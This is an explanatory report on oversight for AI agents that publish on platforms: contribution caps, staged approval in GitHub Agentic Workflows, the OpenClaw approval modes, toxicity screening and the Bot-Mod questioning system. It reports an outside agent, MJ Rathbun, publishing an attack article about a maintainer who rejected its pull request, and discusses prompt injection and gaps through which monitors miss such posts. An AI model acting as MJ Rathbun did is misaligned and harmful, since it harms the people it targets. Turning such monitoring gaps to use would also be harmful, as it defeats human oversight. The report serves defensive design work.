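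GitHub's cap works against a few people who each send many pull requests, but much of the slop in the study came from people who each sent one. The 291 flagged pull requests in Click came from 256 accounts. Unless those accounts had other pull requests open there, even a cap of one would have stopped at most 35 of the 291. In Transformers, 454 came from 298 accounts, so the same cap could have stopped up to 156. The typical contributor had one flagged pull request across all 76 projects, although one had 52.

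The monthly total of flagged pull requests barely changed around the cap's release on 17 June, with 327 in June and 335 in July. These totals do not show whether the cap helped, because the study did not record which projects had turned it on.

### Relief for maintainers and the cost to newcomers

GitHub quotes maintainers who say the cap has helped. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said enthusiastic users had long sent the project many pull requests that needed almost identical review, and that AI had made this worse. Even the OpenClaw project received so many pull requests that it had to build bots to fight spam.

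These accounts are credible, particularly McQuaid's, because he describes the pattern that a cap can control. However, GitHub chose the quotations to promote its own feature, and they include no before-and-after measurements. A project with Click's pattern would probably get much less relief.

How much these limits affect newcomers depends heavily on which setting a project chooses. A cap of three hardly affects someone making a first contribution, who needs only one, but restricting pull requests to collaborators shuts that person out completely. Visual Studio Magazine quotes a developer who called the February settings "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) and said they would "gatekeep new members". Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outside work and had asked for such a setting for years. Both points are fair, but a maintainer who refuses a pull request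 has at least had the chance to see it. The restriction on issues can also hurt the project, because a stranger who finds a serious fault may have no public place there to report it.

Rules based on a project's age or number of contributors can also exclude experienced people. In October 2026, moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum, barred projects that use AI and required all others to be at least a year old and have about three contributors. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) reports that the rules excluded a developer who had maintained a package alone for nine years without any AI. Anyone who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception is permanently banned.

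The data-transfer tool curl has kept its pull requests open by making poor ones easy to reject. Chiang reports that nobody has to review a pull request until it passes all 200 of the project's automated test jobs, and that Stenberg says pull requests have not been a problem. Newcomers face the same tests as everyone else. Reports of security flaws were a problem, because a person has to investigate each one. The share of genuine reports fell from over 15% to under 5%, and in January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to invent flaws. However, test jobs can only filter code and would not have caught an insulting comment.

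### Posts on the agent's own page

Caps on contributions would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh, because they apply to users without write access, and an account has write access to its own repositories. A host could also limit how many public pages a new account may create in a day. The first article would still go online immediately, but an operator would need much longer to publish articles about hundreds of people, and moderators might act on complaints about the first few before the rest appeared.

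## Holding an agent's output for approval before it appears

Limits on how often an agent may post do not stop its first harmful post. Catching it requires separating writing from publishing. In the basic design, the agent submits a draft comment as a request but has no credentials to publish it. A separate program with its own credentials publishes the draft after it passes a set of checks, which may include approval by a person.

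MJ Rathbun's operator had not separated writing from publishing, so the agent that wrote the article about Shambaugh also had an access token that could publish it.

### How GitHub Agentic Workflows publishes a comment

GitHub uses this design in Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that lets maintainers run agents on their own projects. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made the tool available on all its plans on 28 October. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as replying to bug reports, and lists the kinds of changes the agent may request. The tool converts this description into a series of jobs for GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated tasks.

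According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to misuse any access it had. One reason is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or bug report and the agent follows them. An agent without write access can still follow them, but it can't publish the result by itself.

Suppose a user reports a crash and the maintainer has set up an agent to answer. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) and the tool's other documentation describe what happens to the reply:

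1. The agent starts in an isolated container with a token that can read the project but not change it. A firewall limits which websites it can reach. On a public project, the agent normally sees only text from owners, members and collaborators, so the maintainer has to relax this setting before it can read a stranger's report.
2. The agent drafts a reply and submits it through a tool called add_comment. The tool rejects a comment with more than 65,536 characters, 10 mentions of users or 50 links. It saves an acceptable draft to a file and posts nothing.
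3. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage.
4. A second job passes the draft to an AI model, which checks it for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords and malicious code. By default, the process stops if the model finds any of these or if the check itself fails.
5. If the maintainer has added an approval step, the process pauses until a designated reviewer clears it.
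6. A final job, with a token that can write comments, retrieves the draft. It allows one comment per run by default, and if the agent has requested two, it rejects both. It also cleans the text, for example by disabling typed commands and most mentions of other users. Unless the maintainer has let the agent choose where to post, the job ignores any other destination the agent has named and uses the original bug report.
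7. The job adds a footer that identifies the comment as AI-generated and links to a record of the run, and then publishes it.

The approval in step 5 is optional. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that the system may publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on how the maintainer has configured it. A comment can then pass through every stage without anyone reading it. A cautious maintainer can start in the preview mode GitHub describes, which shows each proposed change without making it.

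The system also logs the agent's network traffic and tool use. Similar logs for MJ Rathbun could have shown which pages it fetched before writing the article. They might not have settled whether the operator ordered the attack, because the records GitHub lists for exchanges with the model include only metadata, not full prompts.

### What the protections leave uncovered

The automatic check in step 4 mainly protects software and secrets. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists three default categories, and harassment is not among them. A maintainer can add instructions to look for personal attacks, but can also turn the check off.

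A comment like the one MJ Rathbun posted on matplotlib would probably have passed, because it was short and had one link. The final job would have disabled the mention of Shambaugh, who had not opened that thread, so he might not have received a notification. The job would still have published the accusation, along with the link to the article unless the maintainer had restricted which websites the agent could link to. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may produce inappropriate text that looks legitimate and stays within the limits. It recommends monitoring and periodic review, which would often find such text only after publication.

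Maintainers can also bypass the staged process by giving the agent direct write permission or adding custom jobs that publish its output. GitHub says the standard protections do not fully cover either case. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) also stresses that the protection depends on how each workflow is configured.

A larger gap is that the tool covers only agents that a project's own maintainers set up. MJ Rathbun was an outside agent, so matplotlib's maintainers had no say in how it worked. Maintainers have a good reason to leave the checks on for their own agent, because they have to deal with any bad comments it posts. An operator who sends an agent into strangers' projects has much less reason to keep them on.

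GitLab has adopted part of the same design. DQ Channels' *GitLab agentic automations* reports that each scheduled automation in GitLab 19.6 has its own service account with limited permissions, and that the logs distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. This makes an agent's actions easier to restrict and trace, but separate credentials alone do not delay a post.

### Suggested changes in GitHub Issues

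In July 2026, GitHub released a preview of a lighter form of approval for Issues. Maintainers already used agents to sort incoming reports, and they can now instruct an agent to suggest a change instead of making it. The suggestion appears in a panel on the issue, where a maintainer can accept or decline it. Maintainers can use a search term to find every issue with pending suggestions.

The agent gives a reason for each change and rates its own confidence as high, medium or low. GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others for approval. A project's administrators can change this threshold. Maintainers can focus on the less certain changes and look up the reason for an automatic one later.

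The feature covers labels, types, other data fields, assignments and closing an issue. It does not cover the text of comments, so it would not have held anything MJ Rathbun wrote. It also cannot restrain an agent that ignores its instructions. GitHub calls approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can still make the change directly. In Agentic Workflows, by contrast, an agent with the default permissions has no token that would let it change issues directly.

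### Who could hold the output

The maintainers of a project can hold the output of their own agents, but somebody else would have to hold an outside agent's posts. The four candidates differ in what they can see, who bears the cost and how easily an unwilling operator can avoid the hold:

| Who holds the output | What they can see | Who pays | How an operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instructions, drafts and finished posts | The operator, in time | Approve without reading, or stop asking for approval |
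| Agent framework | Instructions, drafts and each command before it runs | The operator, in interruptions and model fees | Change the settings |
| Model provider | Prompts and drafts handled by its own model | The provider, which may pass the cost to customers | Switch providers or run an open model |
| Platform | The finished post and the account's history | The platform, and users whose posts wait | Hide that the account is an agent's, or publish elsewhere |

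A model provider is poorly placed to hold posts for approval because it supplies the text before anyone publishes it. It could refuse to write an attack on a named person, but it often cannot tell whether a draft is meant for a public page or a private file.

Only the platform can impose a hold on an operator who does not want one. It could give agent accounts an access token that lets them submit posts but not publish them, then publish the posts itself once they are approved. The operator couldn't remove this restriction by changing the agent's settings. But the restriction would work only for accounts that the platform knows belong to agents, so it would give operators another reason not to declare their agents.

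The hold would also have to cover every way of publishing. If GitHub held only comments, an agent could put the same text on its own website, as MJ Rathbun did. Holding the website too would not be enough, because MJ Rathbun's article was also saved as a file in a public repository. GitHub would need to hide new text files from such an account until it had cleared them, which would interfere with ordinary documentation work.

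### What agent frameworks do by default

A framework's default settings matter most for operators who never change them. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, as of May 2026 the framework by default ran commands on the host machine without asking for approval, a setting called "YOLO mode". An operator could instead approve a list of safe commands and have OpenClaw ask about anything else. The settings are in a file on the machine that runs the commands, so an operator can loosen them as easily as tighten them.

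OpenClaw later added an optional "auto" mode, described in its *Safer Than YOLO*. Commands on the approved list run immediately. A second model reviews any other command and may allow it once if the risk is low. If the model is unsure or unavailable, OpenClaw asks a person, who can answer through a messaging service such as Slack or Telegram. OpenClaw kept no approval as the default but said it might eventually make auto mode the default for more users.

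According to OpenClaw's newer documentation, *exec approvals*, a command does not run if nobody is available to approve it, unless the operator has chosen otherwise. This is a sensible default for an agent that works overnight, but it makes no difference if the operator has left approvals off.

KiloClaw, a product built on OpenClaw, takes the opposite approach. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* says that KiloClaw blocks every command on the host machine until the operator creates a list of approved ones. After that, it asks by default about any command not on the list. This shows that the underlying software doesn't require OpenClaw's permissive default. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, falls between the two. According to OpenClaw, Codex has a mode that lets the agent work freely on files in its own workspace but requires a review before it uses the network, which it would need to post anything.

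These settings control commands, and a command may reveal little about the text it publishes. An operator who puts GitHub's command-line tool on the approved list, with no limits on how the agent uses it, has approved every comment the agent posts with it. OpenClaw's reviewing model receives the command and its arguments, so it could read a comment typed into the command. But MJ Rathbun had saved its article in a file and then pushed the file to GitHub. A reviewer who saw only the push command would not have seen what the article said about Shambaugh. To protect people from harassment, a framework would have to recognise which commands publish text and show the reviewer that text.

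A stricter default might have made MJ Rathbun's operator look at the article, or it might have annoyed them into turning approvals off. The second seems more likely, because the operator had told the agent to respond without asking.

### How many reviewers a platform would need

A platform that held posts itself would need enough reviewers to keep up. Suppose agents make 100,000 posts a day, software holds 2% of them, and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. Reviewing those 2,000 posts would take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the platform would need about 17 reviewers on duty every day, or about 24 full-time employees to cover all seven days.

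A large platform could staff this, but the reviewer time needed rises with traffic. Agents started about 3.7 million pull requests a day on GitHub in September, and at that rate the same hold would take almost 3,700 reviewer-hours a day.

The platform could hold far fewer posts by choosing a narrower trigger. It might hold a post only if it comes from a new agent account and discusses a named person. If new accounts write 10% of the 100,000 posts, and 3% of those posts are about a named person, only 300 would need review. They would probably take longer to judge than the average post, because the reviewer would have to read the surrounding discussion:

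| Posts held | Number per day | Minutes each | Reviewer-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts by agents | 100,000 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 2% of posts | 2,000 | 3 | 100 |
| New accounts' posts about a named person | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| The same posts, with more time for context | 300 | 10 | 50 |

The percentages are assumptions, and a platform would have to measure its own. Posts about people might be rare on a code-hosting site but could make up a large share of posts on a social network. The platform would also need software to tell posts about a person from posts that merely mention a username, and any attack the software missed would appear without approval.

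An operator could avoid the narrower trigger by leaving an account idle until it no longer counted as new. The platform can prevent this by ending the hold after reviewers have cleared a set number of posts rather than after a set number of days. This still would not stop an agent that behaves well at first and attacks someone later, so the platform might also hold posts about anyone who has just rejected the agent's work. In the matplotlib case, GitHub could have identified the rejection from its own records.

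The platform could also leave most of the reviewing to operators by sending each held post to its operator and publishing it only if the operator confirmed having read it, perhaps with a passkey. Staff would then review only a sample, or only the posts most likely to be harmful. This would suit operators who are careless but not malicious, and it would leave a record that a person had accepted responsibility for the text.

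### Approval without reading

Reviewers may start to approve posts without reading them when nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 daily posts are serious attacks, and the 2% hold catches eight of them. Reviewers would find one attack in every 250 held posts. If the narrower trigger caught only six, it would let two more attacks through, but one in every 50 held posts would be an attack, so reviewers would have more reason to keep reading.

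Operators face a similar problem with their own agents. OpenClaw describes the mode that asks a person first as "noisy for busy agents", but it gives no figures on how many requests operators receive or how often they approve one without reading it. A high approval rate would not prove that reviewers were inattentive, since careful reviewers would also approve most harmless posts. A platform could measure attention by putting known examples of harassment into the queue and counting how many its reviewers stop.

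An approval should also apply only to the text the reviewer saw. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for a polite comment and publish a different one. OpenClaw does something similar for commands it sends to other connected machines. It saves the exact command before asking for approval, and blocks it if anything has changed since.

### Delays to useful work

Some automation is useful only if it is fast. GitHub's specification says that manual approval gates "create bottlenecks, defeating automation's purpose", and proposes automatic limits and checks instead. The delay can be long even with enough staff. If 2,000 held posts arrive evenly through the day and night, and reviewers clear them all in one eight-hour shift, the average post waits about eight hours. Spreading the same reviewer-hours over 24 hours would remove most of that wait but require night shifts.

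This is a good reason not to hold everything, but it applies to some output more than others. Delaying a security fix can leave users exposed, while an agent's opinion of a volunteer can usually wait until the next day. The approval step in Agentic Workflows is meant for selective use, and GitHub recommends it for sensitive operations. A platform could similarly publish labels, test results and code updates immediately and hold only text about people.

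An approval system would also need a rule for posts that nobody reviews in time. If it publishes them after a deadline, an operator can get an attack through whenever the queue is long. If it rejects them, a shortage of reviewers will block useful posts. Rejection is safer for a narrow category, such as new accounts' posts about named people, provided the system notifies the operator and lets them resubmit.

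### Whether an agent can judge its own output

GitHub Issues uses an agent's own confidence rating to decide which changes need a person's approval. An agent can be confidently wrong, and a prompt injection that persuades it to make a bad change may also persuade it to give that change a high rating. Mistakes in Issues usually do little harm, because a maintainer can restore a label or reopen an issue, but confidence ratings would be a poor way to choose which public posts to hold. The article about Shambaugh expressed no doubt about his motives, so an agent that wrote it would probably have rated its confidence as high.

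A separate model is a better judge, but it may not be fully independent. By default, Agentic Workflows checks a draft with the same AI engine the agent used, and OpenClaw's auto mode uses the agent's own model as the reviewer. Two copies of a model may make the same mistakes, but they do not necessarily work from the same instructions. OpenClaw's reviewer receives details of the command, and its list of inputs does not include the personality file, so it might object to something an agent told not to "stand down" would send. Both systems let users choose a different model for the check.

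### The burden on lawful speech

A hold delays many posts that break no rule. For example, an agent's report that a named maintainer ignored a serious security flaw might be accurate and urgent. Reviewers under pressure may reject such criticism because approving it seems riskier. They also cannot establish, even in 10 minutes, whether an allegation is true.

A hold is less of a burden if it applies only to agents, because an operator who endorses an agent's post can publish it from a personal account without waiting, under the platform's ordinary rules. This may be harder for operators who rely on an agent because of a disability or because they are writing in a language they do not know well. The operator confirmation described above would suit them better than a staff review. People mistaken for agents would also have their posts held, so a text detector's score alone should not trigger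 a hold.

Reviewers can also limit the harm by checking only for specific problems, such as a personal accusation without evidence, private information or a call for others to pursue someone, and releasing everything else without judging whether it is fair or true. If they reject a post, they should tell the operator which rule it broke and allow an appeal to a different reviewer. The 100 hours in the example do not include staff time for appeals.

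## Screening text for harassment and concealed aims

A platform that holds only some of its agents' posts needs software to choose which posts to hold. The software can look for abusive language, compare each post with a written policy, check what the account has done recently, or question the agent about its aims.

### Toxicity classifiers and models that apply a policy

Most automatic screening began with toxicity classifiers. They work like AI-text detectors, but developers train them on comments that people have labelled toxic or harmless.

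The best-known example is Google's Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research, although Google changed the underlying model without publishing version numbers. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users switching to an alternative.

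Classifiers of this type still miss many toxic comments. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested one on 4,000 public comments, of which 316 were toxic. It missed 120 of those and wrongly flagged 118 harmless comments. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 92%. The toxic comments it missed tended to be indirect or rhetorical, while many of the harmless ones it flagged were political or emotional.

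Platforms can now screen posts by giving a language model their rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the platform combines an instruction, the policy and the post in one prompt, and the model estimates the probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform acts on any post whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Staff can change what the system flags by rewriting the policy, without having to label thousands of new examples.

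A policy can be very short. For Wikipedia discussions, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used one that covers any comment containing an insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remark aimed at a person. It exempts disagreement, criticism of edits and "firm but civil language".

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested this approach on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, models with the full policy got these results:

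| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, an openly available model | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's existing system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the roughly 27 violations and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's system, which combines software and human moderators, caught about three and wrongly flagged none. The models clearly find more violations than Bluesky's system, but with so few violations in the sample, the models' ranking could easily change in another test.

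Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a policy that only listed prohibited categories roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Models trained specifically to screen chatbots did worse than general ones. Llama Guard, using its own categories, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts and flagged 15% of a separate set of harmless posts from verified organisations.

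This kind of screening takes fewer resources than human review. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so two copies could screen 100,000 posts a day.

The results apply more to harmful content in general than to harassment, because most of Bluesky's categories concern sexual or violent material. The category closest to personal abuse, "rude", was one of the most subjective. When one model labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, two of the researchers agreed on the better label only 40% of the time. Majumdar and colleagues also judged each post without the surrounding conversation or any page it linked to.

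### Technical language and hidden hostility

Developers write about killing processes and dumping memory, and *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) notes that words such as "kill", "dead" and "dump" can mislead general toxicity detectors. Training a classifier on developers' own discussions should help. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 97% for its system, ToxiShield, on 38,761 pieces of code review text. A language model used to name the type of toxicity reached only 42%.

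ToxiShield did much worse on another set of developer discussions. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) trained its classifier with the original code and data, then ran it on 5,000 GitHub conversations, where its F1 for toxic conversations was 0.148. It often flagged frustrated remarks that were harmless in context. The researchers' own system scored 0.972 on the same conversations, but the comparison favors that system because they had chosen conversations it rated as easy to classify.

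Nemotron-3-Super, a large general model with 120 billion parameters, made the opposite mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave it 898 GitHub conversations that people had labelled. It correctly cleared all 696 harmless ones but missed half of the 202 toxic ones.

The researchers got better results by having people check a small share of a model's decisions. A smaller language model labelled each conversation as toxic or harmless and scored it from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including insults aimed at a person, harsh criticism of code and rising tension. A second program used these scores to find conversations the model had probably mislabelled, and people read those.

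They applied this system to 124,757 conversations from 340 projects. The second program selected 1,874 of them (1.5%), which two researchers reviewed in about 16 hours, roughly half a minute each. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from harmless to toxic, which brought the final count to 946 toxic conversations (0.76%). A check of 4,800 conversations that the system had passed found four toxic ones. At that rate, the system would have missed about 100 toxic conversations in the whole collection, although the sample is consistent with about 30 to 260.

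The model made few mistakes on open insults. The program used to detect its mistakes relied mostly on signs of escalation and subtle criticism, and hardly at all on hostility towards a person. Flagging the model's low-confidence labels caught only 14% of its mistakes, even at the best cut-off, and comparing its labels with a second model's caught 5%. A platform that sends reviewers only low-confidence or disputed posts could therefore miss most of the mistakes.

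### Why a polite attack scores low

MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh would probably have scored low on a toxicity classifier, because accusing someone of prejudice and insecurity requires no swearing, slurs or threats. Much of the rest listed running times and Shambaugh's past contributions, and looked like an ordinary technical argument. A classifier also cannot detect that some of the personal details were invented.

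Toxicity scores appear to miss this kind of harm when a machine writes the text. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied Robert, a social media chatbot in China. Perspective API gave Robert's replies low average scores for toxicity and insult. The researchers then read a sample of exchanges, concentrating on ones that had upset users, and found that the scores often missed harm conveyed through humour, slang or casual phrasing. Because they chose the sample this way, the study does not show how common such misses are.

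Context can help detect implicit attacks. *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (2026) explains that their intent and even their target may be unclear from the comment alone. Its system first checks for explicit abuse, then uses the surrounding conversation to look for implicit attacks.

The agent's comment on matplotlib shows how much a screening result depends on the policy and on what the model can read. In the copy Willison reproduced, the agent tells Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." A model applying the Wikipedia policy might classify this as a belittling remark about a person or as firm criticism of a decision. It would have a much stronger basis for deciding if it could also read the linked article.

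Monitoring conversations for early signs of hostility would have given little warning of MJ Rathbun's article. *Toxicity Ahead* studied 159 GitHub conversations that became toxic and found that the first toxic comment typically came three comments after the discussion started to go wrong. MJ Rathbun went from a closed pull request to a finished article without first arguing in the thread.

### A sample rule for personal attacks

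Since the wording of an attack may look harmless, a platform could also use what it knows about the account and the person it is writing about. For example, it could hold an agent's post if the post names a private person, makes claims about that person's motives, draws on research into them, and follows a recent dispute between them and the agent. The article about Shambaugh plausibly meets all four conditions:

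| Condition | Evidence in the matplotlib case | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Names a private person | The title contains Shambaugh's full name | The name, but not reliably whether the person is private |
| Makes claims about motive | The article attributes the rejection to prejudice and insecurity | A language model can look for such claims, with some errors |
| Draws on research into the person | The agent fetched his profile and searched his past work | Searches through the platform's API and links to past work, but not searches elsewhere |
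| Follows a recent dispute | He had closed the agent's pull request hours earlier | The platform's own records |

The dispute is the easiest condition to check, but the platform would have to choose a time limit, perhaps 30 days, and an operator could wait until it passed. Research is harder to check because GitHub could not see what the agent looked up elsewhere on the web or through another account. A language model could partly make up for this by detecting that the article itself lists Shambaugh's earlier contributions.

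Whether he counts as a private person is debatable. He is a volunteer, but he helps run widely used software, and some people would consider his decisions about it a matter of public interest. Screening software cannot settle this, so the platform could treat everyone as private except defined groups such as elected officials and senior company executives.

The rule would separate MJ Rathbun's article from milder criticism better than a toxicity score would. TomWikiAssist's post about Wikipedia also followed a dispute and named two editors, but it included no research into their lives, so it would not meet all four of the rule's conditions.

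The rule would still catch lawful and useful criticism. For example, after a maintainer rejects an agent's pull request, the agent might post evidence from past cases that the maintainer turns down work out of prejudice against women. That post would meet every condition even if it were accurate, so meeting the conditions can justify holding a post but not removing it automatically.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a model on a sample of online posts about AI. The model wrongly flagged 32 of the 654 posts that people had labelled non-toxic (4.9%). Thirteen criticised AI products or companies in strong language, nine disagreed with the other side without insults, and three reported harassment. The other seven were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks about the writer. At the same error rate, a platform screening 100,000 harmless posts a day would hold about 4,900, including some reports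 of abuse from the people who suffered it.

Requiring all four conditions would reduce these false alarms but miss more attacks. If software detected claims about motive in 80% of attacks and research in 80%, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would detect both in 64%.

Having an ordinary program combine the conditions is safer than asking a language model for one overall verdict. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 2,166 moderation cases involving images and text. The models could often find evidence relevant to a rule but struggled to determine how several rules interacted or whether the evidence was sufficient. The cases did not cover text-only harassment, so the results support this design only indirectly. A platform could ask a model separate questions about motive and research, check its own records for a dispute, and hold the post only if every answer was yes.

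The rule would also have to cover linked pages, because MJ Rathbun's research was in the article, not the comment. A platform that hosted only the comment would have had to fetch the article from another site, which could show the platform's software a different version than readers saw.

### Questioning an agent about its aims

Some harmful posts show no sign of a problem in their wording or the account's recent history. For example, an agent might recommend a product without revealing that its operator sells it. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce Bot-Mod, a system that questions the agent and estimates which aim best explains its answers.

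Bot-Mod covers five possible aims, which the researchers call intents, but not harassment. The one harmless intent is taking part in the discussion with no hidden agenda. The other four are covert promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda, getting others to reveal information or take actions, and spam.

A language model acts as the moderator. It handles each post that has already passed an ordinary content filter as follows:

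1. **Make a first estimate.** The model reads the post and assigns a probability to each of the five intents. Models tend to be overconfident, so Bot-Mod flattens these probabilities:

   P₀(t) = m(t)^(1/T) / the sum of m^(1/T) over all five intents

Here m(t) is the probability the model assigns to intent t, and T is 7.86. If the model assigns one intent 1,000 times the probability of another, the formula reduces the ratio to about 2.4. The result is the prior, Bot-Mod's estimate before it asks any questions.

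2. **Ask a question.** Bot-Mod can ask up to three, which the researchers call probes. One is an unexpected question about how the agent chose where to post. Another asks for details that a moderator could check, such as links the agent has shared. The last confidently states that the agent is serving some outside goal and invites a correction. Bot-Mod picks each from four versions at random, so the agent cannot prepare for the exact wording.

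3. **Score the answer under every intent.** The model starts five new sessions. In each, it takes on one of the intents as its own goal and calculates how likely it would have been to give the agent's answer, word by word. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the answer's score, s(t). Bot-Mod subtracts a baseline, b(t), which is the usual score for answers to that type of question under the same intent. A positive result means that the intent explains the answer better than usual.

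4. **Update the estimate.** Bot-Mod raises the probability of intents that explain the answer well and lowers the others:

   new P(t) ∝ old P(t) × exp(15.4 × [s(t) − b(t)])

The symbol ∝ means that Bot-Mod then rescales the five results so they add up to 1. The number 15.4, which the researchers fitted on training data, controls how much weight an answer gets.

5. **Stop or ask another question.** Bot-Mod stops when the harmless intent, or the four harmful ones together, reach a probability of 98%. Otherwise, it stops after three questions. It flags the agent if the harmful intents add up to at least 50%.

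For example, suppose only two intents are plausible, honest participation at 60% and covert promotion at 40%. The agent's answer scores 0.05 below the baseline for honest participation and 0.05 above it for promotion. This difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of promotion by about 4.7, which raises the probability of promotion to 76%. Bot-Mod would then ask another question or, if it had no questions left, flag the agent.

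### How well Bot-Mod works

The researchers tested Bot-Mod on artificial agents whose aims they knew. GPT-5 wrote the agents' hidden instructions, another model checked them, and three small language models acted as the agents. The agents wrote posts for real Moltbook communities and replied to real posts. The familiar test set had 1,890 posts and comments for the seven communities used in training, and the unfamiliar set had 2,196 for six other communities.

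The main measure was a composite F1. It combines the score for separating harmful from harmless agents, with a weight of 0.7, and the score for naming the harmful intent, with a weight of 0.3. All the methods below used the same moderator model except the fine-tuned classifier, which the researchers trained on 378 examples:

| Method | Composite F1, familiar | Composite F1, unfamiliar | False positive rate, familiar | False positive rate, unfamiliar |
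|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the post once | 0.601 | 0.600 | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Majority of 11 readings | 0.602 | 0.600 | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.591 | 0.519 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| AgentXposed, an earlier questioning system | 0.500 | 0.492 | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| Bot-Mod's questions, with a model judging the answers | 0.655 | 0.661 | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1% | 7.0% |

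Asking questions clearly helped. Bot-Mod's first estimate alone scored 0.610 on familiar data and 0.604 on unfamiliar data. The benefit was largest for comments, which are shorter than posts and reveal less. The evidence for the elaborate scoring is weaker on unfamiliar data, where Bot-Mod's lead over a model that judged the same answers could be due to chance. But that model wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless agents as Bot-Mod did.

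The scoring also made Bot-Mod harder to fool. When the researchers told harmful agents to behave innocently under questioning, the judge caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer of them, while Bot-Mod caught slightly more, apparently because a sudden claim of innocence did not resemble a real participant's answer. The researchers did not test agents with stronger training in deception, or operators who answered the questions themselves.

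These scores are too low for automatic removal. More than 40% of the agents in the tests had harmful aims, a far higher share than most platforms would expect. If 1% of 100,000 posts came from such agents, Bot-Mod, at the rates it achieved on familiar data, would catch 672 of those 1,000 posts and wrongly flag about 9,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Bot-Mod could still help staff decide which agents to investigate if other evidence had already raised suspicion.

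Running Bot-Mod on every post would also take a lot of computation. It made about 18 calls to the moderator model per item, which would come to 1.8 million for 100,000 posts. Lowering the stopping threshold from 98% to 90% cut the average number of questions from 2.9 to 1.8. Bot-Mod's decisions about whether an item was harmful got no worse, but it identified the intent less accurately.

Bot-Mod also depends on agents answering its questions. On a site that people use too, an undeclared agent could ignore those questions, and a person flagged by mistake might reasonably be offended at being told they were serving a hidden goal.

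Bot-Mod would have been a poor fit for MJ Rathbun even if the agent had answered. The system assigns any unlisted aim to the closest of its five intents, and an agent trying to get code accepted might well count as an honest participant. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not account for agents that cause harm despite harmless instructions, and MJ Rathbun may have been one. Rathbun was also openly hostile, proposing in its public log to appeal to the other maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued. Adding harassment as a sixth intent would require new examples and tests, and would help mainly with agents that conceal that aim.

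### Moderation without downvotes on Moltbook

Moltbook has the usual tools for judging posts, including upvotes, downvotes and reputation scores, but its agents almost never downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days in early 2026. The posts had 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, and the comments had only 1,084 downvotes in total. Downvotes were about 0.6% of the votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit.

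The same study and *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used nearly identical categories to measure harmful content on the site. "Toxic" covers harassment, insults and hate speech. "Manipulative" covers pressure such as appeals to fear and demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers scams, leaks of private data and instructions for abuse.

| Category | Zerhoudi and colleagues: 2,494,810 posts and comments | 10a Labs: 228,684 posts |
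|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| All harmful content | 27.6% | 18.3% |

The figures for toxic content are close even though the methods differed. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts labelled by two experts and gave every other item the label of the posts it most resembled. 10a Labs used a language model, and its staff checked about 400 posts by hand. They disagreed with the model most often about manipulation and warned that the model may have flagged too much. The figures for malicious content differ by a factor of almost five, so neither is a reliable estimate for the whole site. 10a Labs's lower figure has better support because a security specialist reviewed the posts it is based on.

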